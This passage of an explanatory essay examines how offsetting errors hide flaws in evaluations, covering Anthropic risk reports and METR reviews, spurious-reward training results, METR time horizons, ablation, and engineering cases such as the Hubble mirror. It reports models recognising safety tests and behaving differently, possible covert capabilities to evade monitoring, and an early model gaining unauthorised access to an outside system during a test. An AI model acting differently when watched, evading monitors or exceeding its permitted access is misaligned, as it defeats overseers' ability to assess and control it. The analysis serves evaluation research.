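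Some evaluators have responded by withholding their conclusions. Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model often recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real emergencies. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another leading model for the same reason. Withholding results is better than reassuring readers with a reported misbehaviour rate of zero, but it leaves the rate in deployment unknown.

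### Clues left by the author of a test

Developers increasingly use AI agents to write their tests, which may make the tests easier to recognise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give the example of an AI agent that saves a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, as `scheming_test.py`. The model being tested would see the name if it could list nearby files. Bowkis and colleagues think a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer may not think to check for it.

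Revealing file names are easy to search for automatically, but other clues are subtler. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from small features of its style, so they might recognise an AI-written scenario as a test even if none of the file names reveal it. A revealing file name is arguably more damaging, because it reveals the test's purpose as well as its existence. In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, it was knowing the purpose that changed how models behaved.

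## Risk reports whose conclusion was accepted and whose evidence was not

In risk reports, developers rate how likely their models are to help cause a catastrophe, based on test results, staff opinions and usage records. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 and repeatedly agreed with the rating but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. A right answer from a faulty method may be a sign of compensating errors, but the risk may also have been low for reasons that had little to do with the method.

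### A survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. One section covers the danger that AI systems will automate research and advance technology faster than people can manage. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this "very low" because it judged that Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all the work of the company's researchers.

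Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 at which Anthropic stopped ruling out that a model had this ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

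METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 respondents had put it at 40%, Anthropic could have published the same sentence. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage.

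The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff were told at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher danger level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Even so, five of the 16 initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify their responses and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them moved to the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this as a no. METR (2026) treated that decision as a significant fault in its original review. An accurate summary would have been 11 answers below 50% at first and 15 after the follow-up, with one missing. METR saw summaries of the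 conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount and restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements in supporting software but the risk report had dropped. Both corrections make the description of the survey more accurate, but neither fixes the survey's weaknesses.

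METR also questioned the step from the survey to the rating. If AI systems ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously without full automation. METR judged the main steps as follows:

| Step in Anthropic's argument | Reasoning | Does METR agree with the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research | Significant issues | Yes |
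| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

METR thus accepted the premise and the conclusion without being sure that one followed from the other.

### The evidence METR used instead

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence from elsewhere. METR had measured how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, as part of a series of estimates that it has had to correct, and had seen early results from another test, MirrorCode. The public had also been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic privately supplied more data, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR found this data useful but not sufficient.

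Public use had also influenced METR's review of a separate Anthropic report in March, on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the organisations using it. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer cannot have this evidence when deciding whether to release a model, and never gets it for a model kept for internal use.

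A lack of known incidents is also reassuring only to the extent that the search for them was thorough. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its earlier search had missed. These showed that in January an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this happened during a hacking test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, and that the model had been told it was in a simulation. The earlier search had covered about 141,000 transcripts, and a wider search of about 481 million found no further incidents of similar severity.

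The break-in was far from a catastrophe and did not happen in public use, so it does not overturn METR's conclusions. But METR had counted the weeks without a known incident after the release as evidence, while Anthropic had unread records of an incident involving an early version of the same model.

### Whether the survey's faults offset each other

For the February rating to be a case of compensating errors, some faults must have raised the estimate of risk while others lowered it. The faults that METR identified seem to have had these effects:

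| Fault | Likely effect on estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Wording that suggested the expected answer | Lower |
| Follow-up only with staff who gave worrying answers | Lower |
| Missing answer counted as a no | Lower |
| "Modest" left out of the published summary | Lower |
| Partial automation ignored | Lower |
| Lowest option covering everything below 50% | Hides how high the risk might be |
| Only 16 responses | More random error |
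| Staff poor at judging AI's effect on their work | Unknown |

The last fault is the most likely to have caused an error in the other direction. METR doubts staff judgement because of its own trials. In one from 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had cut their working time by 20%, when the tools had lengthened it by 19%. If Anthropic's staff overrated Opus 4.6 in the same way, this would have offset some of the pressure towards reassuring answers. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which could reflect differences between jobs but also makes the estimates harder to trust. However, METR especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could judge what it might do with better tools, and that could lead to errors in either direction. Nobody has measured these effects, so we can't conclude that they cancelled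 out.

The automated test that gave 0.613 may also have overrated the model. But Anthropic did not let that result decide the rating, so an error in it could not have offset the survey's faults.

The correct rating has a simpler explanation. "Very low" was the lowest possible rating, so a method that errs towards low ratings will be right when the true risk is very low, whatever the size of its error and without a second error to offset it. Similarly, a kitchen scale that reads 5 kg too low but cannot show less than zero is right when it is empty, but it also shows zero with 3 kg of flour on it.

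### The August argument about misalignment

Anthropic's next report covered the models it had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, Model 2, that it used only internally. One section concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to important systems might, for example, tamper with safety research. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

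The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers three kinds of misalignment. For each, it combines how likely or harmful the misalignment is with the chance that Anthropic would stop it from causing a catastrophe.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or harm | Chance of preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, appearing only in particular contexts | Low expected harm | Likely |
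| Unknown, appearing across most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic adds that it has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen, and that the risk of someone deliberately building a misaligned model is low. Much of the argument depends on the section's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's tests and monitoring. If a model could evade them, a clean record would show very little, unknown kinds of misalignment would be more likely, and Anthropic would be less likely to stop them.

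In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

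The review was relatively light, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor edits but changed none of the reviewers' conclusions.

A fault in another safeguard supports their caution. In February, Anthropic listed classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, among its main protections against chemical and biological weapons. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic later disclosed an unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

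Anthropic had already conceded some of METR's points. In its list of limitations, it warns that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and may have forms of misalignment that are harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also warns that capabilities and behaviour may change suddenly as models grow. Each of these would make the risk higher than stated.

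### The same total from different factors

Anthropic raised its rating to "low" while noting that the evidence could still support "very low". This caution may have offset too much trust in its monitoring, but is hard to call a compensating error, because the safety margin was deliberate and METR did not call the rating too high.

A more serious possibility resembles the two plutonium libraries that predict the same k_eff from different data. Suppose the risk is the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. In this invented example, two analysts agree about the current model and disagree about why it is safe:

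| | Model is capable | Safeguards fail | Current risk | Risk if the next model is 80% likely to be capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who trusts the safeguards | 20% | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Analyst who trusts the capability limits | 4% | 25% | 1% | 20% |

If the second analyst is right, the first made two fivefold errors that cancel exactly. A reviewer who checked only the current risk would approve both estimates.

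METR's disagreement with Anthropic might be a case of compensating errors, but there is evidence for only one of the two. Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic overrated its monitoring, but nobody has shown that Anthropic underrated the limits on its models' capabilities, and its first claim is about such a limit. Anthropic also gives most of its estimates in words such as "unlikely", so an outsider cannot check whether two errors would be the same size. On present evidence, the August rating is correct but inadequately supported.

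### When the next model is more capable

The February survey shows why inadequate evidence is a problem even when the conclusion is true. Suppose a survey like this gives a reassuring result for 95% of models that cannot replace a researcher and 60% of those that can. If other evidence puts the chance that a model can replace a researcher at 2%, a reassuring survey lowers it to 1.3%. If that chance is 40% for a later model, the same result lowers it only to 30%. The survey is equally weak in both cases, but for the earlier model, other evidence had already made this capability very unlikely.

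That other evidence was changing within months. In May, METR had relied on signs that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had far more access for this review, but readers did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore learn METR's conclusion but cannot judge how well the evidence supports it.

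Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months. Anthropic planned to publish a risk report every three to six months, so a rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities may stop being true before the next report.

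## Finding offsetting errors by ablation

Suppose a model's true score on a safety test is 40. One error in the pipeline adds 12 points and another takes away 11, so the developer sees 41. Repairing the errors separately and together gives four possible scores:

| | Second error present | Second error repaired |
|---|---|---|
| First error present | 41 | 52 |
| First error repaired | 29 | 40 |

A developer who expects a score of about 40 would accept 41. Either repair alone moves the score at least 11 points away from 40, so a developer who judges repairs by the score will undo it. The score is 40 only when both repairs are made together.

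A correct repair that makes the score look worse is a sign that something else is wrong. If the engineer knows from the code that the first error added exactly 12 points, and 40 is the right score, then the remaining errors must add up to −11. The expected score may be wrong instead, but either way the repair has exposed a problem that wasn't visible in the original score of 41. The sensible response is to keep the repair, treat the new score as provisional and look for the remaining errors.

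This reasoning needs evidence, other than the change in score, that the repair is correct, because repairs can be wrong too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards and graders, describes an attempt to strengthen coding tests that had accepted wrong solutions. Language models wrote the new tests, 61.9% of which were defective and rejected the correct solution.

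### Better parts in a worse system

Large systems often chain together machine-learning models that different teams train separately. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied "self-defeating improvements", which make one model better on its own test but worsen a later model that uses its output. The later model stays worse even after its team retrains it.

In one of their examples, the errors of two models cancel in a third. A simplified version has four equally large groups of points, which the system must label green or red:

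| Group | Correct label | First model | Second model | Improved first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | green | green | green |
| 2 | green | red | red | green |
| 3 | red | green | red | green |
| 4 | red | red | green | red |

The first and second models each label half the points correctly. The third model receives only their two labels, and it can learn to answer green when they agree and red when they disagree, which is always right. The improved first model labels three quarters of the points correctly. But the first two models now give groups 2 and 3 the same pair of labels, so the third model cannot distinguish those groups and is right at most three quarters of the time. A perfect first model would bring the system back to 100%, just as the second repair brings the score back to 40.

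The researchers also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system like one a self-driving car might use. One model estimates depth from a pair of cameras, and others use the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. A new training method cut the depth model's average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the car detector's score fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and the score of one of two pedestrian detectors fell from 34.4 to 27.6.

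Compensating errors were probably not the cause here. The new method was more accurate for objects within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian test included only people within 20 metres, so the researchers suspected that poor estimates for distant people were harming the detector's training. When they removed distant people from the training data, the new method raised the score from 30.5 to 34.2. A worse result after a repair is therefore a reason to investigate, but compensating errors are only one possible cause.

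### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

An ablation can also remove a part that works, to test whether the result depends on it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this to a common method of training language models in mathematics. The model answers each problem several times, a program gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the others, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. They replaced the correct rewards with worse ones and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

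| What the program rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about which answers are right, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain in accuracy that correct rewards did. A developer whose reward program broke and returned random numbers would have seen accuracy rise from 49% to 71%, and probably concluded that the program worked.

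The fault was visible in most other model families. Llama, from Meta, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, usually improved little or got worse when trained with the uninformative rewards. Repeating the training on a second family would have been an easy way to expose a broken reward.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code in its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Code appeared in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of answers contained code. Forcing every answer to begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

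The researchers then combined changes and found effects that testing each reward alone would have missed. When they rewarded boxed answers only if the answers contained no Python, the Qwen model stopped improving. When they added the same condition to the reward for wrong answers, the model improved on MATH-500 as much as before. An OLMo model got worse with either reward alone, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points once the researchers added the no-Python condition. That model wrote code in 98% of its answers and was worse at mathematics when it did.

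Random rewards can change a model only if they push it in some direction. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the push to clipping, a rule that limits how far each round of training can move the model. If the limit is 20%, clipping removes further upward pushes but not downward ones once a word's probability has risen by more than 20%, and does the reverse once it has fallen by more than 20%. Random pushes therefore tend to return the probability to where it started.

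The clipping rule works differently for words that are already very likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word that starts with a probability of 85%. A 20% rise would take it to 102%, which is impossible, so the downward pull never begins. Training therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs improved or worsened by chance.

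In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation. They calculate a limit on the effect of clipping and argue that the effect is too weak to teach the model anything useful. In their account, clipping makes the answers less varied, but this alone does not make them more accurate.

### The leaked benchmark

Wu, Zhang and their colleagues suspected that the Qwen model had already seen the MATH-500 problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem word for word.

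The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained the Qwen model on those. Combining their results with the earlier ones gives another two-by-two table:

| | MATH-500 | New arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | large gain | steady gain |
| Random rewards | large gain | no reliable gain |

The right column shows that correct rewards matter, but someone who changed only the reward would see just the left column and conclude that they hardly do. If the researchers are right about the leak, two faults offset each other in the lower left cell, where the random rewards taught the model no mathematics but the leaked problems let its score improve anyway.

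The comparison is imperfect because long arithmetic expressions are a different kind of task and the researchers gave partial rewards for near misses. The 2025 AIME, a school mathematics contest, is closer to MATH-500, and its problems were published after the models' training data cutoff. On those problems, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

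In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the leaked answers inside the network. As the model trained on wrong rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to it, but the text of the problems became less so. The researchers traced the retrieval of memorised answers largely to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular neurons there. They found no such memorisation in the Llama and OLMo models they tested.

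Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven popular papers on this kind of training, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. In most of the papers, the reported starting accuracy was well below what the untrained model could achieve with suitable prompts and settings. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model did much better without the official chat format, and that training largely brought it up to that level. If the developer measures the starting point badly, training that only teaches a model the answer format looks like an improvement in mathematics.

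Contamination cannot explain every result. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an OLMo 2 model trained with random rewards on prompts that gave an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random text instead of a problem. Its accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a developer can learn how much of a gain depends on the reward by repeating the training with random rewards and comparing the two gains.

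### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are a widely used measure of how capable AI models are. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR tests each model on about 230 tasks and fits the curve

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

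Until 3 March 2026, the fitting program also included a penalty on β², which made every curve too shallow. METR called the penalty a mistake, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, with little effect in between, so a check on a model of middling ability could have missed it.

A researcher at METR then reanalysed the results, mostly by changing one assumption at a time:

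| Change | Effect on 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Remove the penalty | up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Use another reasonable curve | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 36% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |

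METR describes only the penalty as a mistake, and the other rows as reasonable alternatives. For instance, it found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the public tasks. But if the original choices were errors, they mostly raised the 50% horizon for recent models, rather than offsetting each other like the errors of +12 and −11. Each correction would lower the horizon, so making one would not hide the need for the others.

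The effects do not simply add up, however. The reanalysis includes some combinations for Opus 4.6:

| | Task lengths as estimated | Adjusted for errors in task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min |

If the two changes acted independently, reductions of 40% and 36% would leave a horizon of about 4 hours 35 minutes, but the combined result is 45 minutes longer. The effects of another pair overlap almost completely. Giving every model's curve the same steepness lowers the horizon by about 30%, and adjusting for errors in task lengths lowers it by 36%, but doing both lowers it by only 34%.

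The adjustment for task lengths is very uncertain. The researcher cannot rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60% for the best models. Most of the alternatives also fall within METR's published margins of error, which often extend to half or double the estimate.

### A better record that earned a lower score

One change in the reanalysis exposed a problem without anyone needing to know the correct horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. The researcher changed its results on all tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

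This is a failed monotonicity test. A measure of ability is monotonic if improving some results and worsening none can never lower the score.

The curve fails the test because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If the predicted success rate is 99.9% and the model achieves 90%, the fit is so poor that the program makes the whole curve shallower. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, so the shallower curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length. Removing the failures allows a steeper curve. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate, almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Together, these figures imply that the two curves cross between five and six hours. The altered record gets a higher predicted success rate below that length and a lower one above it.

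The change substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of METR's tasks. Running the same test on earlier models would have suggested that the method was sound.

The program could have passed a comparison with the expected horizon despite this fault. A monotonicity test compares two outputs of the same program, so there is no expected value for anyone to adjust the results towards. Similarly, to choose between curves, the researcher checked how well each one predicted results left out of the fit, rather than which horizon looked plausible. The curve with the same steepness for every model predicted these results best.

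### Planting faults on purpose

Developers can also add an error and see whether anyone notices. In *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?*, Leotta, Olianas and colleagues (2019) used a program to make 576 faulty versions of a small neural network and 732 of a logistic regression program. Each version had one altered line, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and they ran them all on nine datasets.

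| Result of the run | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The altered line never ran | 39% | 51% |
| The line ran but accuracy stayed the same | 25% | 25% |
| The program failed | 27% | 18% |
| Accuracy changed | 9% | 5% |

About two thirds or more of the faults were therefore silent. Many were in code that the run did not need, such as code that handles more than two categories when the dataset had only two. A fault like this can have no effect until the developer changes the data. But accuracy also stayed the same in almost half of the runs that did execute the altered line.

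One fault in the logistic regression program reduced accuracy by 4 percentage points on a set of heart disease records and by 85 points on a set of body measurements. Someone who had tested the program only on the heart disease records might have accepted it.

Accuracy rose in about 14% of the runs in which it changed. A planted fault that improves the result is as suspicious as a repair that worsens it, because the fault may be offsetting an existing error. On datasets this small, though, chance is often a more likely explanation.

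Leotta and colleagues planted one fault at a time, so their experiment does not show how often two faults cancel. A developer could extend it by planting pairs of faults with opposite effects in an evaluation, for example by duplicating 20 insults and deleting 20 sets of weapons instructions. If the usual checks miss these pairs, they cannot be trusted to catch an accidental one.

### Separate tests of the parts

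Nuclear regulators have a rule aimed directly at compensating errors. Before a company can rely on a computer simulation of a reactor accident, it must compare the simulation with experiments. *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), guidance for US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, requires two kinds of experiment. Separate-effects tests examine one physical process at a time, such as the transfer of heat from metal to water. Integral tests examine how the processes work together.

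Under the NRC's guidance, companies must compare the simulation with every important quantity measured in the experiments to show that good predictions of one quantity "do not result from compensating errors". Reviewers must check these comparisons, and the NRC warns that compensating errors often indicate that somebody tuned the simulation to an integral test.

Its example is an accident in which a reactor loses its cooling water and emergency pumps refill the core. A simulation correctly predicted the highest temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel, but it was wrong about how much of the core was filled with steam rather than water. Because the amount of steam strongly affects that temperature, another error must have offset this one.

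The NRC also expects companies to run all the tests on one frozen version of the simulation, with the same settings they will use for the real reactor, so that they can't adjust it differently to pass each test. A company can't defend a simulation by showing that one part is cautious, because another part may err in the opposite direction.

The guidance is not legally binding, and a later version is less strict. In 2013, the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* for a small reactor called mPower kept the warning about compensating errors but required new separate-effects and integral tests only where existing knowledge and data were insufficient.

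An AI developer could apply the same approach by giving each stage of an evaluation an input with a known correct output. The logging program would receive 80 answers and should record each exactly once. The grader would receive transcripts that people had already labelled. These tests would reveal the errors of +12 and −11 separately, so they could not cancel out. The developer would still need to test the whole pipeline, because two stages that work correctly alone can be incompatible, for example if they use different file formats.

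### What ablation can miss

Testing every combination of repairs soon becomes impractical. Two possible repairs give four versions of a pipeline, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. A developer can instead run the original version, a version with all the repairs, versions with each repair alone, and versions that each leave out one repair. Ten repairs then need 22 runs. If a repair has a different effect alone than alongside the others, it interacts with at least one of them, and the developer can test smaller groups.

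Even a single run with every change in place can reveal harm that testing each change alone misses. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system for detecting fake medical images that proposes and tests changes to itself. In one round it adopted seven changes that had each proved safe alone. Together, they reversed the balance between its two kinds of error. The system then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fake ones, and ten further rounds did not fix the problem.

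Ablation also tests only the parts that somebody thinks to change. For instance, when Anthropic suppressed test awareness, it left the contrived pressure in its scenarios unchanged.

Another difficulty is that trained networks can partly repair themselves. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that after they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. If a layer contributes 10 points to a score and later layers make up 7 when it is removed, the score falls by only 3 and the layer looks unimportant. Researchers can avoid this by holding the later layers at their original outputs while removing the earlier one. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that the repair is usually incomplete and varies greatly between prompts. It sometimes overshoots, so removing a useful part can appear to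 improve the score.

Errors can cancel within the ablation test itself. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of how a network works by replacing some of the network's internal activity with activity from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Researchers accept the explanation if the network performs as well on average as before. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) reports that, in artificial examples with known correct explanations, wrong explanations sometimes passed the test because the replacements improved performance on some inputs and worsened it on others.

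Suppose a network's error is 1 on half of its inputs and 3 on the other half, for an average of 2. If the replacements change the error to 2 on every input, the average is still 2 and the wrong explanation passes. Comparing the errors input by input would show that every one had changed.

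## Finding offsetting errors by redundant measurement

Unlike ablation, a second measurement can reveal errors that nobody suspects, provided that those errors affect the two measurements differently.

In the safety test with a true score of 40, errors of +12 and −11 give a score of 41. Repeating the test gives 41 again. A second test with no errors gives 40, which seems to confirm the first result. A test that shares the +12 error but not the −11 error gives 52, which is the first sign that something is wrong. EUCLID's reaction ratios served as this kind of test for the plutonium data, as did the laboratory samples for the meter in ROCKET AF.

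### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss a fault with probability *m*. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *m*². If the misses have a correlation of φ, the probability is

*m*² + φ·*m*(1 − *m*)

To see why, count each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The covariance of the two counts is the probability that both checks miss, minus *m*². Each count has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*), and φ is the covariance divided by that variance. With *m* = 10%, the results are:

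| φ | Both checks miss | Share of one check's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

If two checks each catch 90% of faults and their misses have a correlation of φ = 0.6, the second catches only 36% of the faults that the first missed. An independent second check that catches only 40% of all faults would do slightly better, leaving 6% of faults undetected by both checks instead of 6.4%. A less accurate check can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors are independent of the first check's.

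### The Hubble mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and discovered within two months that it could not focus properly. NASA's *Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traced the fault to the main mirror, which was too flat towards its edge. The error was about 0.4 wavelengths of light, ten times the tolerance.

The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had shaped the mirror by repeatedly testing it and polishing away whatever errors the test showed. The test used a reflective null corrector, a device of two small mirrors and a lens that makes a correctly shaped telescope mirror look like a simple sphere. The device's spacings had to be correct to 0.01 mm, but the lens was 1.3 mm too far from one of the small mirrors. To position the lens, technicians had bounced light off the end of a metal rod. A cap with a small hole covered the end, and some of the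 cap's nonreflecting coating had broken away. The investigators concluded that the light had most likely reflected off the cap instead.

If the device adds an error *e* to every reading, polishing until the reading is zero leaves a mirror with an error of −*e*. The two errors cancel in the reading, just as the warfarin doses offset the meter's error in ROCKET AF. Perkin-Elmer then used the same device for the acceptance test, and it again read zero. The mirror fitted the device's faulty template to within 0.014 wavelengths, better than the contract required.

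Two other instruments showed the fault. An inverse null corrector, built to imitate a perfect mirror, revealed a distortion whenever staff used it to align the apparatus, but they blamed the inverse corrector itself. A refractive null corrector, made only of lenses, also showed the distortion when they used it to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. They discounted that result because they considered the instrument less precise.

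The investigators found that the inverse corrector was accurate to 0.14 wavelengths and the refractive corrector to 0.02. Both were accurate enough to reveal an error of 0.4 wavelengths, although Perkin-Elmer believed that only the reflective device could measure to 0.01. The company's engineers called the reflective device "certified" and the others "uncertified" without defining either word, and the investigators found no record of the certification.

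An end-to-end test at full precision would have cost about as much as the telescope's whole optical assembly, but a much cruder test could have caught this error. Late in the project, an advisory group recommended simple tests for gross errors, but managers worried about cost and delay and saw little risk of such an error.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers have tried to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

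Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson compared the outputs with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

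Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so choosing programmers from different places had not prevented them.

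Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method at UCLA, objected that the experiment had tested a "casual programming process" and that more rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. One of his former students said the acceptance tests were too small. Avizienis also maintained that a UCLA experiment had produced different results, with very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiment had not tested whether programs fail independently. Counting identical faults does not test this, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. Their best evidence was a NASA-led study of 20 programs that also rejected independence. One of their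 critics had taken part in that study, and its programs were developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended.

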